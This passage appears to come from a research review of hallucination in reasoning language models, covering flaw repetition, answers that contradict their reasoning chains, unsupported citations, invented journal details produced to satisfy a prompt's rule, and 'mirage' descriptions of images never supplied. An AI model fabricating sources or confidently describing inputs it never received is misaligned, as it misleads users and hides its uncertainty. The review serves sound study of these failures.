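All four models with both stages improved on both tests. The average over the two tests fell for every model with only one stage, though by just 0.4 points for Qwen3-14B.

Yao and colleagues didn't train the models, so differences in data, size or the developers' skill could explain part of this pattern. The comparison for Qwen3-32B is better controlled because it uses the same weights with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning helped that model, but by only 0.9 and 4.0 points.

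Lower accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean more false statements, since missing answers count as wrong. In one example, DeepMath-Zero had to recall a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*. It repeated nearly the same invented quotation many times and never gave a valid answer.

Yao and colleagues call this behaviour flaw repetition. The chain keeps returning to the same faulty idea, sometimes in new words, until it reaches its length limit. Their second behaviour, think-answer mismatch, is a kind of non-entailment in which the final answer differs from the one the chain reached. They used Qwen3-32B to check for both in the wrong responses of three models.

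| Model | Flaw repetition: SimpleQA | TriviaQA | Mismatch: SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B, both stages | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero, reinforcement only | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Distilled Qwen model, imitation only | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Both behaviours were more common in DeepMath-Zero than in the GLM model, but even in DeepMath-Zero, more than three quarters of the wrong responses showed neither. Many of these were probably ordinary failures of recall. The paper gives the size of the distilled model as 7 billion parameters in one place and 32 billion in another.

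In the paper's example of a mismatch, which concerns the founder of the jazz band Red Hot Peppers, the model settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning chain but wrote that it was "not entirely confident". It then gave Fred Hager as its final answer, with no sign of doubt. The paper lists Keppard as the right answer, but the founder was Jelly Roll Morton, so the chain and the final answer were both wrong. A consistency check would have caught the switch, but it would have missed the error if the model had kept Keppard as its final answer.

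Training also affected how closely agreement between samples matched accuracy. Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times. If a model is well calibrated, answers it gives in eight out of ten attempts are right about 80% of the time. Training reduced the average gap between agreement and accuracy from 0.146 to 0.120 for the GLM model, but increased it from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B.

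The paper also claims that training with only one stage removes information about uncertainty from the activations, but its evidence can't support this. The evidence is the accuracy of probes that predict whether an answer will be right. Nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores, which suggests a copying error or probes that always predict "right". One is 15.5%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

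### More effort and access to the web

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on open-ended questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automatic judge looked up the source and read its full text where possible. A claim counted as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't fully support it. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions and graded each response as a whole.

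Unlike the definition of hallucinated reasoning used here, this measure leaves out errors of pure reasoning and includes true claims with the wrong citation. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge's verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched human labels 87.9% of the time.

Reasoning lowered GPT-5's average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate barely changed, from 75.8% without reasoning to 76.8% with it. More reasoning effort didn't reliably lower hallucination rates, for example on legal questions.

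| Model | No reasoning | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not tested | 46.2% | 44.7% | 44.8% |

Higher effort also tends to produce longer answers with more claims. The sample from Claude Opus 4.5 grew from 1,184 claims at low effort to 1,454 at high effort. The hallucination rate fell slightly, but the number of hallucinated claims rose from about 547 to 651.

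*HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' statements with a known reference world, includes the Claude 4.6 models. On its hardest tasks, reasoning reduced hallucination modestly, from 19.5% to 17.8% for Opus and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Sonnet.

Web search made a larger difference in *HalluHard*, lowering the average hallucination rate from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. On research questions, Fan and colleagues separated faulty references from real references that didn't support the claim.

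| Model | Faulty reference | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminated faulty references, but the models often cited real papers for claims those papers didn't make. A reader who checks only that the paper exists will miss this error. The models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so better access to full texts might make the error less common.

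Depending on the model, about 4 to 20% of the incorrect references in the first response came back later in the conversation.

### Meeting a rule at the cost of the facts

Real sources with false details also appeared in a study of literature recommendations. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, without web access, for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The prompt required every field to be filled in, including volume and page numbers, and allowed no explanation, so a model couldn't say that it knew fewer than ten suitable articles. The task was deliberately difficult, since much of the best-known work in computer science appeared at conferences rather than in journals.

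Each model did the task with and without reasoning, except Gemini, which used as little reasoning as possible in the second condition. Twenty students searched Google Scholar for the 250 records from each condition. The last row of the table shows the records left after subtracting the three kinds of error. These should be real journal articles, though some had wrong details such as the year.

| Type of record | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | Reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | High reasoning |
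|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper that openly breaks the rule | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper falsely presented as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Remaining records | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

(For invented papers by GPT-5.2 without reasoning, the paper also prints 8.8%, but its count of 20 out of 250 gives 8.0%.)

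Without reasoning, the models often named a conference paper and gave the correct conference. With reasoning, they sometimes attributed the paper to a journal instead. In one record, a model attributed Autoformer, a NeurIPS conference paper, to *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* and invented a volume and issue. Of the 57 invented papers, 25 were surveys, whose titles are easy to make up for any topic.

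The increase in distorted records was statistically significant for both models, but the increase in invented papers was significant only for Gemini. The tests treated all records as independent, but the records came in lists of ten, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the test results suggest.

Niimi describes the result as a trade of honest rule violations for distortions that are harder to detect. The last row shows that this was only part of the change, since most of the records that stopped breaking the rule became real journal articles. The share of apparently rule-following records that were distorted or invented fell from 51% to 25% for GPT-5.2 and from 38% to 34% for Gemini. But many more records now appeared to follow the rule, so the average number of false ones per list of ten rose from 1.3 to 2.2 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.3 to 2.5 for Gemini.

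Guided search that scores only the final answer can similarly favor reasoning with false steps, as long as the answer is right. In this case, the journal rule checks only whether a citation is to a journal and not whether its bibliographic details are true, so it accepts a false journal citation and rejects an accurate conference citation.

Niimi also scored each record for accuracy regardless of the rule, from 0 for an invented paper to 2 for a real one with correct details. With reasoning, the average rose from 1.48 to 1.56 for GPT-5.2 and fell from 1.57 to 1.37 for Gemini. Niimi didn't examine the chains of thought, so the results don't show how the models arrived at the false details. A prompt that allowed shorter lists might have prevented many of them, which would fit the argument that models guess when they get no credit for abstaining.

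### Explanations of images that nobody sent

Most of the papers in Niimi's task existed, whereas in *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models to interpret images that they had never received. Their 200 questions, in 20 categories, include "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning the missing image or expressing uncertainty. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised this rate to 90–100% for most models. GPT-5 wrote a radiology report on a nonexistent chest X-ray. When asked about the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both with details that would fit a real slide.

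Asadi and colleagues call this behaviour a mirage to distinguish it from hallucination, which they define as adding false details to a real task. In a mirage, the model invents the input itself. By the definition used in this report, a mirage is hallucinated reasoning because the explanation starts from a false premise about what the image contains. If the answer happens to be right, the response is a false-positive solution.

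Models often answered questions about images correctly without seeing the images. On MicroVQA, a multiple-choice microscopy test, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of questions correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Random guessing among five options would give 20%. Across six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. Easy guessing explains part of that figure. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 70% of the time with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

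Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On one of them, accuracy was lower with this prompt in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. Choosing a prompt by accuracy alone would therefore favor the one that leads the model to invent an image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it proceeds as if an image were present. The experiment doesn't establish that mechanism, since the instruction to guess could change the answers in other ways.

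Researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On a held-out test, it beat the leading image models and scored more than 10% above radiologists on average. This showed that the questions contain patterns a model can use to answer them without the images. The model's explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations, although it could not process images.

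*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that training leads models to answer questions about missing images as if the images were there. If many questions can be answered without the image, a model that ignores images does almost as well in training as one that uses them. The training data also contain no examples with missing images, so the model doesn't learn to point out that an image is missing. The paper suggests that the model instead assumes the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. People tend to publish noteworthy images, which could explain why Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed so many serious diseases from missing medical images.

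The models produced fewer mirages in their ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interface that researchers use. Asadi and colleagues infer that the chat products have extra safeguards. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt brought the behaviour back. A rate measured through one interface may therefore not apply to another, even for the same model.

### What developers report about newer models

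Developers can report far lower hallucination rates than outside researchers do. According to Aigazine's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, 0.8% of the reasoning version's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. In *HalluHard*, the same version had a hallucination rate of 53.8% without web search. None of these figures is a general hallucination rate for the model, because OpenAI used prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while *HalluHard* used questions about obscure details and counted every unsupported citation.

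OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 replaced those for GPT-5 (1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses) and GPT-5.1 (1.5% and 8.8%). GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so a newer model isn't necessarily more accurate. GPT-5.2 now has successors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The same caution applies to hallucination tests because GPT-5.2's rate depends so much on the questions.

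Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of factual questions correctly from memory and 83.8% on a separate test with web search. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30.6% and 73.2% correctly on the same tests. A low score may partly reflect questions the model declined to answer.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. In June 2026, Anthropic described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. The 65.6% that *HalluHard* reports for Sonnet 4.5 is therefore probably too high for Sonnet 5.

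In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. Mythos 5.1 would therefore rank higher on accuracy alone, as o4-mini did in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison.
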